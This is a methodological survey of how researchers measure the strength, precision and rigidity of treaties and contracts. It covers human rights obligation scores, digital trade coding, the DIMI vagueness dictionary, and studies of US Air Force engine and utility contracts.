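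The coders counted an obligation as "demanding" if it was strong and precise and required the state to act domestically. The treaty's score was its number of demanding obligations.

Three treaty provisions show what each test adds. The women's rights convention requires states that join it to grant women equal rights with men to acquire, change or retain their nationality. This duty seems to pass all three tests, because it is firm and specific, and a state with unequal nationality laws would have to amend them. The children's rights convention obliges states to ensure a child's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible", which is firm but much less precise. The women's convention also requires states to report to the United Nations within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. This duty is firm and precise, but a state fulfils it by sending a report abroad.

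The test of domestic action makes little difference in practice, since 91% of the obligations pass it, and the researchers found that dropping it would not alter the measure. The score therefore depends mostly on strength and precision. It is less suitable for studying obligation alone, because a firm but vague duty and a precise but weak one both count as "not demanding". Researchers who keep the separate codes can test whether strength or precision matters.

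The score also depends on layout. Coders count two duties as one unit if drafters put them in one sentence, but as two units if drafters put them in separate sub-paragraphs. Longer treaties also tend to score higher. A treaty with 40 demanding obligations among 120 provisions has a higher count than one with 30 among 40, but a lower share (33% against 75%). Mulesky and colleagues have good reason to prefer the count, because each additional demanding obligation gives critics another ground on which to challenge a government. The share is better for describing a treaty's general tone.

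### Ratification and reservations

If demanding obligations are burdensome, governments should be slower to accept treaties that contain many of them. *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?* (Mulesky and Sandholtz 2019), an earlier version of the study, tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time if it hasn't already happened. Adding 15 demanding obligations reduced the likelihood of ratification by nearly 20%, about as much as moving from a democracy to an autocracy. If each obligation has the same proportional effect, that is about 1.5% per obligation. The 2024 article, which Zvobgo joined as a co-author, also found strong support for the link.

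The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only ten treaties. The data include many states and years, but the number of demanding obligations takes at most ten values, and the treaties also differ in age, subject and political history. The researchers controlled for various features of the treaties, but it is hard to rule out every other explanation with so few treaties. Some treaties also don't fit the pattern. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, is long and detailed, yet every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

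Reservations provide a better test, because they can apply to individual provisions. A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, tries to exclude or change the legal effect of part of it. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky 2020) found that states were more likely to enter reservations to demanding provisions, and that regime type and legal system did not fully explain the pattern. A state's general hostility to human rights treaties cannot easily explain why it enters reservations to some provisions of a treaty and not others.

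Reservations to particular provisions are rare. An updated version of the data has 1,013 in 77,821 observations, or about 1.3%. Even if a demanding provision were twice as likely as the average one to attract a reservation, states would accept it without one more than 97% of the time. The finding is good evidence that governments notice the wording of individual provisions, but a coder could not use it to predict which provisions a particular government will reject.

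Subject matter may also explain some of the effect. Governments have often made reservations to the women's convention's provisions on nationality and family life, which are firm and fairly specific but also conflict with religious or customary law in some countries. They have also often made reservations to its clause on sending disputes to arbitration or the ICJ. That clause doesn't appear to require any domestic action, so it would not count as demanding, and the convention expressly allows states to opt out of the clause.

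"Demanding" describes the text of a provision, but how hard it is to comply also depends on the state. A country whose nationality law already treats men and women equally has nothing to change. To measure this difficulty, researchers would need to compare each provision with each country's law at the time, but comparable data on domestic law are not available for all ten treaties.

### Soft and hard provisions on digital trade

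Another way to code provisions is to check every agreement against a list of topics. The TAPED dataset, which Mira Burri and colleagues at the University of Lucerne built, does this for clauses on electronic commerce and data in several hundred trade agreements. Its coders check whether an agreement covers a topic, such as customs duties on digital products or the free flow of data across borders, and grade how strongly it commits the parties. A missing topic gets 0, a soft commitment 1, a mixed one 2 and a hard one 3. Soft commitments include promises to cooperate or to make best efforts. Hard commitments oblige a party to comply, and another party could enforce them.

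Starting from a list of topics makes agreements much easier to compare. Two treaties may have the same number of firm provisions, but coding by topic can show that only one firmly protects data flows. It also prevents a treaty from scoring higher because it divides a duty into sub-paragraphs. But coders can only find what is on the list, so they have to extend it when negotiators take up something new, such as rules on artificial intelligence.

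The mixed grade can lower an agreement's score when the parties promise more. An agreement that bans customs duties on electronic transmissions earns a 3 on that topic. If the parties also promise to cooperate on the topic, they have promised slightly more, but a coder who then calls it mixed will lower the grade to 2, which could also lower an average of such grades. Researchers can avoid this by recording the hardest commitment on each topic and noting separately whether there are softer ones.

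### Commitments in G7 and G20 texts

Summit communiqués from the G7 and G20, two groups of major economies, are political documents and do not legally bind their members. Because every statement in them has the same legal status, researchers can study only how strong each one is. The G7 and G20 Research Groups, based at the University of Toronto, first identify which statements are commitments. A commitment must be a specific, public and collective promise of future action towards an identifiable goal. Praise for past work and general statements of belief in open markets do not qualify. If one sentence contains two separate promises, the researchers can record two commitments.

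This test mostly concerns whether the leaders promised to do something, so a commitment can pass it without being precise. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term", but did not define an inefficient subsidy or set a date. In 2016 the G7 leaders made a similar promise with a deadline of 2025. Both are commitments, although the later one is more precise.

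The groups then choose a selection of commitments and grade each member's compliance. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The groups often convert the average to a percentage, so that +0.5 becomes 75%. These grades measure conduct after the summit, not obligation. A weak commitment that every member keeps scores higher than a firm one that no member keeps.

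### Where modal verbs mislead

Modal verbs are good evidence of obligation in many treaties. In a 2020 judgment in Guyana v. Venezuela, the ICJ read "shall" in a convention as imposing an obligation. Many foreign ministries also give their negotiators lists of words to use or avoid.

The lists sometimes give a verb a meaning that ordinary readers would not expect. Malaysia told the UN that it uses "shall" for binding obligations, and "may" and "will" for non-binding commitments. Portugal also described "will" as a verb for non-binding texts, and the Helsinki Final Act uses it that way. But in a company's policy, "will" is often the firmest verb used. Some researchers have ranked the verbs in AI developers' safety frameworks from "must" to "may". Anyone using such a ranking needs to decide where "will" belongs for the kind of document they are coding.

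The same verb can also have different effects in different instruments. The ICJ held that "undertake" in the Genocide Convention creates a legal obligation to prevent genocide. In a 2002 declaration on the South China Sea, China and the Southeast Asian states "undertake" to settle their disputes peacefully, but an arbitral tribunal decided that the declaration was not a legally binding agreement on dispute settlement. The tribunal pointed out that nobody had doubted that the Genocide Convention was a treaty. Coders should therefore establish an instrument's legal status before they interpret its verbs.

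Other difficulties come from the words around the verb:

| Provision | Code from the modal verb alone | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture, Article 2(3): a superior's order "may not be invoked" to justify torture | Weak, because of "may" | An absolute prohibition |
| Migrant workers' convention, Article 18(1): migrant workers "shall have the right" to equality before the courts | Strong, but apparently a duty of migrant workers | A strong duty of the state |
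| Paris Agreement, Article 7.9: each party "shall, as appropriate" plan for adaptation | Strong | A binding duty that leaves much to the party's judgment |
| Pacific trade pact (CPTPP), Article 14.5(2): each party "shall endeavour" to avoid unnecessary regulatory burdens on electronic transactions | Strong | A binding duty to try |

A program that parses modal verbs will make all of these mistakes unless its rules also cover negation, the grammatical subject and any qualifying phrase. The rules also need rewriting for other languages. French treaties, for example, often express an obligation with an ordinary verb in the present tense instead of an equivalent of "shall".

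"Shall endeavour" is harder to code, because the coder has to decide what obligation means. The paragraph just before the one in the table requires each party to "maintain a legal framework" for electronic transactions consistent with certain international principles. Both paragraphs are in the same treaty and use "shall", so a coder who only counted modal verbs would score them equally. Under TAPED's definitions, the duty to maintain a framework looks hard and the duty to endeavour soft. Abbott and colleagues would also rate the second as weaker, since they place "endeavor" among hortatory obligations.

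But a party to the trade pact that made no effort to avoid unnecessary burdens would break the treaty. The provision is weak because the party owes only an attempt, and another government would find it very hard to prove the attempt inadequate. A duty of effort can also be quite demanding, like the "stringent" due diligence that ITLOS read into Article 192.

A codebook can handle this by recording the verb separately from what the party owes, with categories for achieving a result, making an effort and merely considering something. "Shall endeavour" is then coded as a mandatory duty of effort, and "should reduce" as a recommendation to achieve a result. Researchers who need a single soft-to-hard score can still combine the codes, but readers will be able to see that ranking a binding duty to try above or below a non-binding target was the researchers' choice.

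## Coding precision: expert scales, targets and word lists

A text can require a party to achieve a result without defining that result exactly, so coders need to measure precision separately. Abbott and colleagues' five-step precision scale came without a codebook, so later researchers devised their own measures. Some asked trained coders to judge whole agreements, some searched for particular content such as a numerical target, and others counted vague words. These methods can give opposite results for the same text.

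### Koremenos's four-point scale

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos led a project that coded a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's published treaty series. According to Koremenos and Hong's *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, the coders put each agreement in one of four categories, from very vague to very precise, mainly by asking how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying.

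The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 forbids exporting members to exceed the quotas in its appendix. Koremenos and Hong treat that kind of provision as very precise, since anyone with the export figures can check compliance. The Antarctic Treaty bans "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Koremenos and Hong call this somewhat precise, because the examples help but do not cover everything the term includes. The African Charter on human rights protects the expression of opinions "within the law", which they call somewhat vague because the boundaries of the right are unclear.

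The grades differed a good deal between subjects:

| Subject | Agreements | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment | 43 | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights | 41 | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security | 47 | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |
| All | 234 | 2% | 15% | 53% | 30% |

Two people coded every agreement independently. They disagreed on about 4% of the project's 375 questions, but many of those questions, such as whether an agreement provides for penalties, were much easier than the one about precision. A third coder therefore rechecked every agreement for precision alone and changed 15% of the grades, all but one by a single step. If that coder had not seen the earlier grades, an 85% match on this distribution would give an alpha of about 0.75 for unordered categories, and more for ordered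 ones. But the third coder was revising existing grades, which probably made agreement higher than it would have been in a blind test.

Koremenos and Hong used the grades to study why human rights agreements are so vague. They distinguish two bargaining problems. In a distribution problem, states want different versions of an agreement. In a coordination problem, states must settle on exactly the same outcome, or cooperation may leave them worse off. Two rivals cutting their missiles have a coordination problem, because the one that cuts more may wish it had never signed. States that agree to end child labour don't have this problem, because a government that protects everyone under 18 would still rather its neighbour protect children under 15 than protect none. A vague definition of "child" therefore lets both of them join.

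Of the human rights agreements, 51% had a distribution problem without a coordination problem, compared with 16% of the whole sample. The American Convention on Human Rights is one example. Twelve of the 23 members of the Organization of American States allowed abortion in certain cases, and the negotiators agreed to protect life "in general, from the moment of conception". The words "in general" let governments with opposite abortion laws accept the same article.

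In a regression with subject as the only predictor, the odds of a higher precision grade were about a quarter as high for human rights agreements as for security agreements. When Koremenos and Hong also controlled for the number of parties and the bargaining problems, the ratio rose to a little over half and was no longer statistically significant. Their conclusion that the effect of subject practically disappears is too strong, because the 95% interval around the new estimate still includes the original one. The evidence on bargaining problems is better. The odds of a higher grade were about six times as high for agreements with a coordination problem as for those with only a distribution problem.

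The method risks some circularity because the coders inferred the bargaining problems partly from the agreements. Koremenos and Hong stress that separate coders handled the two tasks, but Koremenos helped settle disagreements in one and took part in the other. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos makes the same general argument, that imprecision is a rational choice by states that want to cooperate.

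### Numerical targets

A simpler method, which researchers have used on environmental agreements, is to check whether a text contains a specific target or quota. Two coders will nearly always agree on the answer. The method also gives sensible results for the ozone agreements, since the Montreal Protocol contains specific targets and the earlier Vienna Convention does not.

But the answer is only yes or no, so a treaty with one target gets the same code as a treaty with fifty. A duty to "cut emissions by 30% by 2035" also passes the check, even though it doesn't specify the gases or the starting year. A government could then choose the year when its emissions were highest as the starting year, and might already have met the target.

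The check is least useful where targets are rare. For example, the rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable is quite exact, but it would fail the check because it contains no number. Most human rights provisions would fail for the same reason, whether or not their wording is vague.

### Clauses in investment treaties

Researchers who study one type of agreement can write a more detailed checklist. Bilateral investment treaties protect investors from one country when they invest in the other, and usually let them take the host government to arbitration. Manger and Peinhardt built a precision index for these treaties using text-matching software calibrated on treaties they had scored by hand. They found a pronounced increase in precision, which they attribute to capital-exporting countries learning what the older wording could mean by watching arbitrations, and especially by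 facing claims themselves.

Tarald Laudal Berge and Wolfgang Alschner describe another index in *Reforming Investment Treaties*, an article for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Berge used a UN mapping of the contents of more than 2,500 treaties to score their precision from 0 to 1. A treaty scores higher if, for example, it names an outside standard for interpreting its obligations. The average score rose markedly in the last few years of the data, which end in 2017.

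Berge and Alschner found no sign that more precise treaties lowered the risk of claims, as governments had expected them to. One possible reason is that arbitrators had seen few of the newer treaties. The treaties that investors relied on were six years old on average in the mid-1990s and almost 20 years old by the time of the article.

Another possibility is that the index gives higher scores to clauses that settle little. Suppose a treaty promises investors "fair and equitable treatment" and adds that this means whatever customary international law requires. The reference to an outside standard raises the treaty's score. But lawyers have argued for decades about what customary law requires here, so the addition may tell an investor little about what the government owes.

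Clause coding works best when researchers know in advance what a precise version of each clause looks like. They have to write a new checklist for each subject, and scores from different checklists are not comparable. An investment treaty that scores 0.6 on one index is not necessarily more precise than a fisheries treaty that scores 0.4 on another.

### A dictionary of vague words

The dictionary-based measure of imprecision (DIMI) works on any subject because it counts words that can appear in any agreement. The political scientists who designed it collected 473 articles that cited either of the two papers by Abbott and his co-authors from 2000 and had been cited at least five times themselves. They searched these articles, along with books and other works that the articles referred to, for words that scholars had treated as signs of imprecision. Seven words form the core of the dictionary: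 "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from *The Oxford Thesaurus of English* brought the total to 54.

Linguists regard most words as fuzzy to some degree, and a list of all of them would be useless, so DIMI's designers wanted only words that reveal an intention to widen the scope for interpretation. They left out expressions such as "good faith" and "common interest", though they accept that these are imprecise too. A program cannot observe intention, so the measure depends on the assumption that negotiators habitually use the listed words to widen that scope.

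The formula is simple:

DIMI = sentences with at least one listed word / all sentences

A score of 0 means that no sentence contains a listed word, and 1 means that every sentence does. A sentence with three listed words counts once, because the designers follow linguists who say that one vague word makes the whole sentence vague. The designers also treat colons and semicolons as sentence endings, and drop fragments of four words or fewer.

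Here is an invented river treaty of ten sentences:

| | Sentence | Listed words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parties establish a River Commission. | None |
| 2 | The Commission shall meet every March. | None |
| 3 | Each party shall appoint two members. | None |
| 4 | Each party shall take appropriate measures to keep pollution at reasonable levels. | "appropriate", "reasonable" |
| 5 | No factory shall discharge more than five kilograms of mercury a year. | None |
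| 6 | A party shall close any factory that exceeds this limit within 30 days. | None |
| 7 | The Commission may inspect a factory if it considers this necessary. | "necessary" |
| 8 | A permit is necessary for every new factory. | "necessary" |
| 9 | The parties shall cooperate in good faith to protect the river. | None |
| 10 | Either party may withdraw by giving one year's notice. | None |

Three of the ten sentences contain a listed word, so the score is 0.3. Most lawyers would dispute two of the codes. Sentence 8 counts as imprecise although it states a strict requirement, and sentence 9 counts as precise although the duty is very loose. The two errors happen to cancel out, so correcting them leaves the score at 0.3.

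Punctuation can also change the score without changing what anyone must do. If the drafters joined sentences 4 and 7 with "and", the treaty would have two imprecise sentences out of nine, and its score would fall to 0.22. Joining sentences 1 and 2 instead would raise the score to 0.33.

DIMI's designers respond well to concerns about "necessary", the word that worries critics most. They point out that treaties almost always express strict requirements with "shall", and often use "necessary" in phrases that leave room for judgment, such as "if deemed necessary". They also repeated their main analysis, leaving out one of the seven core words each time, and the results held.

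### Results for 76 founding treaties

The designers applied DIMI to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, almost 20,000 sentences, leaving out preambles, annexes and protocols. On average, 9.3% of a treaty's sentences contained a listed word. The lowest score was zero, for the Bangkok Declaration that created the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The highest was 23.4%, for the Helsinki Final Act, the founding text of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

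"Necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable" appeared in more than 1,500 imprecise sentences, while the next seven words together appeared in about 500. In practice, DIMI's 54-word list works much like a list of three. This makes it easy to check by hand, but it also means that a few drafting habits can change the scores a lot.

The designers then tested whether imprecision correlated with four features of an organisation. They expected more imprecision where there were many founding states, where one founder was much more powerful than the rest, and where members delegated more authority to the organisation's staff and other agents. They expected less where states pooled authority, for instance by giving up national vetoes, because a vague treaty would then expose them to decisions they had not foreseen.

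Two of the four expectations held. Having exactly one major power among the founders was associated with a 15-percentage-point increase in the share of imprecise sentences, and moving from the lowest to the highest level of delegation with a 20-point increase. The number of founders and the degree of pooling showed no clear association. The designers present these results as correlations, not causal effects.

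Both estimates are surprisingly large, since they add up to 35 points and the most and least precise treaties in the sample are only 23.4 points apart, so they are better evidence of the direction of the associations than of their size.

The power result held when the designers removed three outlying organisations, but not when they replaced the major-power variable with a measure of how concentrated material power was among all members. In another check, they dropped the idea of contagion and divided the number of listed words by the total number of words, after removing common ones such as "the". The two versions of DIMI correlated at 0.93, and the power result held, but the *p*-value for delegation rose to 0.107, just above the usual cut-offs. The delegation result therefore depends partly on counting sentences, though a change of that size does not refute the association.

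A bigger concern is that DIMI may partly measure delegation. Treaties often delegate by letting a body act when it considers action "necessary" or "appropriate", as in sentence 7 of the river treaty. The designers' examples include one such clause, which gives the Council of the European Free Trade Association wide latitude over the establishment of businesses in other member states. The more such powers a treaty grants, the more listed words it is likely to contain, even if its other rules are exact.

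Expert coding gives some independent support for the link. Koremenos and Hong cite earlier work by Koremenos in which less precise agreements were more likely to delegate dispute settlement to an international body. The coders in that work judged how easy it was to recognise compliance rather than counting words, so the same objection is weaker here.

### Helsinki, ASEAN and the European Union

Abbott and colleagues rated the Helsinki Final Act "high" on precision, but under DIMI it is the least precise of the 76 texts. This is partly because the Act is long and uneven. Its clause on military manoeuvres is exact, but its provision on how long states may take over visa requests is vague. A reader interested in arms control will remember the troop numbers, whereas DIMI weights every sentence equally.

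The two verdicts also use different standards. More than three quarters of the Act's sentences contain no listed word, so someone choosing between "high" and "low" could still reasonably choose "high". The ranking shows only that the Act has a larger share of listed words than the other 75 texts.

DIMI's designers think the Act's score fits its history. Negotiators argued over the wording for two and a half years, in thousands of official sessions, and deliberately created a political forum without legal obligations. This history makes it plausible that they added many qualifying words on purpose, but it does not show that the finished text is harder to apply than the other 75 texts.

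The Bangkok Declaration, a very short document from 1967, is a more serious problem for DIMI because it gets a perfect score for precision. Its aims include faster economic growth and the promotion of regional peace and stability, but it sets no target for either. A coder who asked how easily a breach could be recognised would probably call most of it vague.

The designers reply that the score matches what specialists have written about ASEAN. The founders wanted cooperation to develop slowly, negotiated the text in a few meetings with little controversy, and left no basis for reading it expansively. The designers acknowledge that ASEAN can look fuzzy in other ways, such as its lack of structured decision-making, but say they measure only the language of the treaty. They also report that a treaty's length and precision are only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.2).

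These replies don't answer the objection, which is about the language. "Promote peace" is vague but contains none of the listed words. The history also suggests why those words are missing. Negotiators add "appropriate" or "where necessary" when a sentence might commit them to something they dislike. The founders of ASEAN promised so little that they had hardly anything to qualify, whereas the governments at Helsinki disagreed about nearly everything. DIMI may therefore be a better measure of how heavily negotiators hedged a text than of how exactly it defines conduct.

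Experts also disagree about how precise the European Union is. Abbott and colleagues described it as highly precise, while Hooghe and colleagues later called it an organisation of "studied imprecision". DIMI's designers open with this dispute to argue for a replicable measure, though they accept that the disagreement partly reflects different definitions.

A word count can establish how often the founding treaty uses certain words, but the experts may well be describing different bodies of law. An expert who reads only the treaty can reasonably call the EU imprecise, while one who includes the case law can call it precise, because the case law filled in the vague competition articles. Before choosing a measure, researchers need to decide whether to code the treaty alone or include the case law.

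### What the measures miss

The differences are easier to see in single clauses. The table applies the question that Koremenos's coders asked, the check for numbers and DIMI's seven core words to five provisions:

| Provision | Is a breach easy to recognise? | Number? | Core word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act: 21 days' notice of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 24: archives inviolable at any time | Mostly | No | No |
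| Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 192: protect the marine environment | No | No | No |
| American Convention on Human Rights, Article 4(1): life protected "in general" from conception | Not for abortion | No | No |
| Vienna Ozone Convention, Article 2(1): "appropriate measures" against harm from changes in the ozone layer | No | No | Yes |

The core words identify only one of the three vague provisions, and the check for numbers identifies only one of the two exact ones. Expert judgment does better here because a person can consider what the whole clause means, but it is slower, and other experts may code the same clause differently.

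DIMI explicitly excludes several sources of flexibility, including caveats, options that let a state choose how to comply, contradictions between provisions, and gaps where a treaty is silent on something important, because it is meant to measure only the precision of the language. That is a fair reason to leave out gaps, which have no words to count. It is less convincing for caveats and options, because "unless national law provides otherwise" is language too, and it can weaken a duty far more than "appropriate" does.

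DIMI also gives every sentence equal weight. Replacing the river treaty's mercury limit with "reasonable amounts" would raise the score by exactly as much as having the Commission meet "at reasonable intervals", though the first change could poison people. The designers accept that imprecision matters more in some sentences, but say they have found no effective way to weight them. They suggest applying DIMI to selected provisions, such as the human rights clauses of several treaties. This would help a lot, though someone would still have to choose the provisions.

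Another problem is that a word can be broad without being vague. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) distinguishes vagueness, which blurs the edge of a category, from generality, which makes the category larger. "Harmful gases" is vague because people can disagree about how much harm is enough. "All gases" is more general but hardly vague. Neither phrase contains a core DIMI word or a number.

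The distinction matters when circumstances change. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans chemical warfare in about 350 words, and Canfil reports that states kept reading it to cover new weapons over five decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages. It combines a general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons with detailed lists that govern declarations and inspections. The general ban stayed current, but the lists went out of date, and members had to amend them to add the nerve agents known as novichok.

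Canfil also tested the idea in an experiment with 450 legal professionals, who wrote opinions on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. The experiment varied how precise the treaty was, how new the technology was and whether the client government had a strong interest in a permissive answer. General wording made the lawyers more likely to settle on the same, more restrictive reading, even when the technology was new and the client wanted more freedom. The participants were competing for prizes for persuasive writing, so the result is evidence of how lawyers argue and only indirect evidence of what governments do. The result still gives coders a good reason to record how broad a category is separately from how clearly its boundary is defined.

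## Coding contracts: completeness and rigidity

A contract can be very precise and still be incomplete. Suppose a caterer agrees to deliver 500 sandwiches to a school every weekday at €3 each. Anyone can check whether the caterer complied, so Koremenos's coders would probably have called the clause very precise. But the contract is incomplete because it doesn't cover what happens if snow closes the school.

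A complete contract would state what each party owes in every circumstance. No real contract does this, because the parties cannot foresee everything, and it takes time and money to agree on what should happen in the events they can foresee and write it down.

### Discretion and rigidity

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, derive incompleteness from these writing costs and distinguish two forms of it: discretion, where the contract does not specify the parties' behaviour in enough detail, and rigidity, where their obligations do not depend enough on outside events.

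The sandwich contract is rigid in this sense. If a sandwich costs €2 to make and nobody else wants it, each snow day wastes €1,000 of food and work. If snow closes the school three days a year, the waste is €3,000 a year, and a clause cancelling deliveries on snow days is well worth €500 in legal fees. A burst pipe that closes the school for one day every twenty years wastes only €50 a year on average. In a one-year contract, a €500 clause about burst pipes would cost far more than it saved, so the parties leave it out.

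A contract that instead required "a suitable lunch" every weekday would give the caterer discretion. The caterer could switch to soup when bread is scarce, but could also save money by serving bread and margarine. To prevent that, the school would have to describe ingredients and portions, which also costs money. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) models the cost of writing a contract as proportional to its detail, whether the detail describes outside events or the parties' conduct.

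Discretion is easier for a coder to find than rigidity, because it often appears in words such as "suitable". Rigidity in Battigalli and Maggi's sense is a missing condition, so the text contains nothing to count. To find it, a coder would need a list of events that the contract ought to cover, and would have to know the business to write one.

Later researchers have instead used "rigidity" to mean the presence of clauses that fix procedures and penalties in advance. The two meanings can conflict. A clause on snow days makes the sandwich contract less rigid in Battigalli and Maggi's sense, but if it also sets a notice procedure and a fine for late notice, it makes the contract more rigid in the later sense.

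### Air Force engine contracts

A more complete contract gives each side less opportunity to exploit the other later, but takes more work to design. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, tested whether parties weigh this tradeoff when they decide how complete to make a contract, using data on the pricing procedures in US Air Force contracts for aircraft engines.

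Reynolds (1989), in *Relational Contract*, a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, explains the coding in detail. Reynolds spent 81 days at an Air Force installation reading 13 contracts and about 1,500 modifications to them. They covered every purchase of two interchangeable engines from two manufacturers, which gave 44 purchases between 1970 and 1987. Reynolds scored each purchase from 1 to 9 by how firmly the parties had fixed the price at the outset:

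| Score | Type of price | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Firm fixed price | Nothing |
| 8 | Fixed price with economic adjustment | The price follows labour and material costs by a formula |
| 7 | Fixed price with partial economic adjustment | As above, for part of the price |
| 6 | Ceiling price with economic adjustment | The parties negotiate a firm price later, under a ceiling that can move |
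| 5 | Ceiling price | The parties negotiate a firm price later, under a set ceiling |
| 4 | Incentive price with firm targets | The parties share any difference between actual and target cost |
| 2–3 | Ceiling price, then an incentive price | The parties have yet to settle the incentive terms |
| 1 | Incentive price with successive targets | The parties renegotiate the targets themselves |

For example, a contractor with an incentive price and a 60/40 split would lose $4,000 of its profit if it overran a $100,000 target by $10,000.

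Reynolds expected three things to affect the score. The first was the time until delivery, since more can change in five years than in one. The second was technological uncertainty, which Reynolds measured by the number of engineering changes the Air Force approved between one purchase and the next. The third was the contractor's reputation, measured by the number of decided legal disputes involving the contractor, its parent company and its sister companies over about five years.

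As expected, price terms were looser when delivery was further off and when the technology was more uncertain, and tighter when the contractor had been in more disputes. Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties chose how complete to make their contracts with the aim of minimising the costs of contracting.

The sample is small, however, and the 44 purchases are not independent, since they came from 13 contracts, 12 of them with the same manufacturer. That manufacturer's dispute count rose from 2 in 1970 to 14 in 1984. By then the Air Force also knew the engine much better, and with so few contracts it is hard to tell whether the disputes or this knowledge made prices tighter. The dispute count is also a rough guide to how the company treated the Air Force, because it includes cases that the manufacturer won and cases that private citizens brought.

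The scale has two problems. First, it assumes that its steps are about equal in size. Air Force contracting officers told Reynolds that they were, but this is still a strong assumption, though the results also held in an ordered probit, which uses only the ranking of the steps. Second, that ranking is inconsistent at one point. Reynolds's text describes a plain ceiling price as tighter than one with an adjustment formula, but the numbering scores the plain ceiling lower.

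Reynolds gives a firm fixed price the top score because it leaves the parties nothing about the price to settle later. By Battigalli and Maggi's definition, it is also the most rigid price, because it stays the same whatever happens to costs. A price that follows an index is more complete in their sense, but Reynolds scores it one step lower. The scale therefore measures how much the parties settled in advance, and only for the price. A contract that fixed the price to the dollar but left the quality of the engine open would still get the top score.

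### Rigidity words in company filings

In *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz (2016) asked whether contracts that face public scrutiny are more rigid than ordinary commercial ones. They had more than 200,000 contracts, too many to read individually as Reynolds did with 13, so they used a program to count words.

They expected so because an official who signs a contract has to worry about political opponents, rival bidders and interest groups, any of whom may attack the deal even if it is honest. In their model, the official chooses the level of rigidity *R* that minimises

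*T*₀ρ(*R*)τ(*R*) + *K*(*R*)

where *T*₀ is the political cost of a successful challenge, ρ the probability that someone brings one, τ the probability that it succeeds, and *K* the cost of contracting. Extra rigidity makes challenges rarer and weaker but raises *K*. The more an official stands to lose from a challenge, the more rigid the contract should be.

The contracts came from EDGAR, the database in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes company filings. Companies with publicly traded securities must attach important contracts to their annual reports, and the researchers downloaded 206,677 of these contracts from 1998 to 2013. They dropped unreadable files, filings they could not match to a company and industry, and filings from finance and public administration, which left 143,743 contracts.

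Moszoro and colleagues then classed each contract as public or private by the industry of the company that filed it. "Public" contracts were those filed by utilities, such as electricity and water companies, and by "quasi-regulated" businesses, such as railways and broadcasters. A contract between a private power company and a private supplier therefore counts as public. They acknowledge that truly public contracts would include those of governments, which do not file such reports.

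Finally, they used keywords in the first 100 lines to pick out commercial contracts, leaving out any that also looked like employment, consulting or finance agreements. This reduced the sample to 7,190 documents, of which 4,831 were amendments. The main comparison of public and private contracts uses the other 2,359, only 230 of which were public.

The program counted keywords in seven categories. The last column gives the difference in keyword frequency between utilities and private companies, converted from the coefficients in the main regression:

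| Category | Keywords, with their variants | Utilities compared with private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | arbitration, conciliation, settlement, whereas | +44% |
| Certification | certification, regulation | +19% |
| Evaluation | obligation, quality, scrutiny | +42% |
| Litigation | dispute, indictment, jury, litigation | +69% |
| Penalties | fine, penalty, sanction | +26% |
| Termination | dissolution, termination | −12% (not significant) |
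| Design | anticipation, planning, scenario | +8% (not significant) |

Raw counts would mostly reveal which contracts were longest, so the researchers divided by length. Formatting code in the files made an ordinary word count unreliable. They therefore measured length by the geometric mean of the counts of "the", "and" and "of", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

rigidity = ln(keywords in the category / length)

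If a contract contains "the" 400 times, "and" 200 times and "of" 100 times, its length is measured as the cube root of 400 × 200 × 100, or 200. If it also contains ten penalty words, its score is ln(10/200), or about −3.0.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a contract with no penalty words gets no penalty score and drops out of that comparison. Of the 2,359 main contracts, only 1,044 are in the litigation regression and only 487 are in the design regression. The percentages in the table therefore compare only contracts that use such words. They don't show whether utilities are more likely to include a penalty clause, which many readers would take "more rigid" to mean.

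Moszoro and colleagues summarise the effect as about 30% more arbitration, evaluation, litigation and penalty clauses, which is at the low end of what the coefficients imply. Utility contracts were also roughly 25% longer, and a utility's filing was about 10 percentage points more likely to be an amendment. For the quasi-regulated companies, none of the seven differences in keyword frequency was statistically significant.

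Within the public group, arbitration words were about 37% more frequent and litigation words about 26% more frequent in states where the last election for governor was won by under ten points than in other states. The other five categories showed no clear difference. This is only modest support for the political explanation, especially since the governor was not a party to most of these contracts.

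They also counted eight words and phrases that suggest flexibility, including "reasonable", "timely" and "good faith". Utilities used these about 5% more than private companies, but the difference was not statistically significant. A coder should therefore count rigid and flexible wording separately rather than place them on one scale, since a contract can promise "reasonable" efforts in one clause and set a fine for lateness in the next.

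### French parking contracts

The American filings cover everything from software licences to coal, so utilities may use more rigid wording because of what they buy. *Political contestability and public contract rigidity* (2019), by Jean Beuve and colleagues, deals with this problem by comparing public administrations' and private corporations' contracts for a single standard product, car parking in France. The public contracts had more rigidity clauses, and even more where political risks were greater. Because the product is the same, the French study is better evidence than the American one that the type of buyer affects rigidity.

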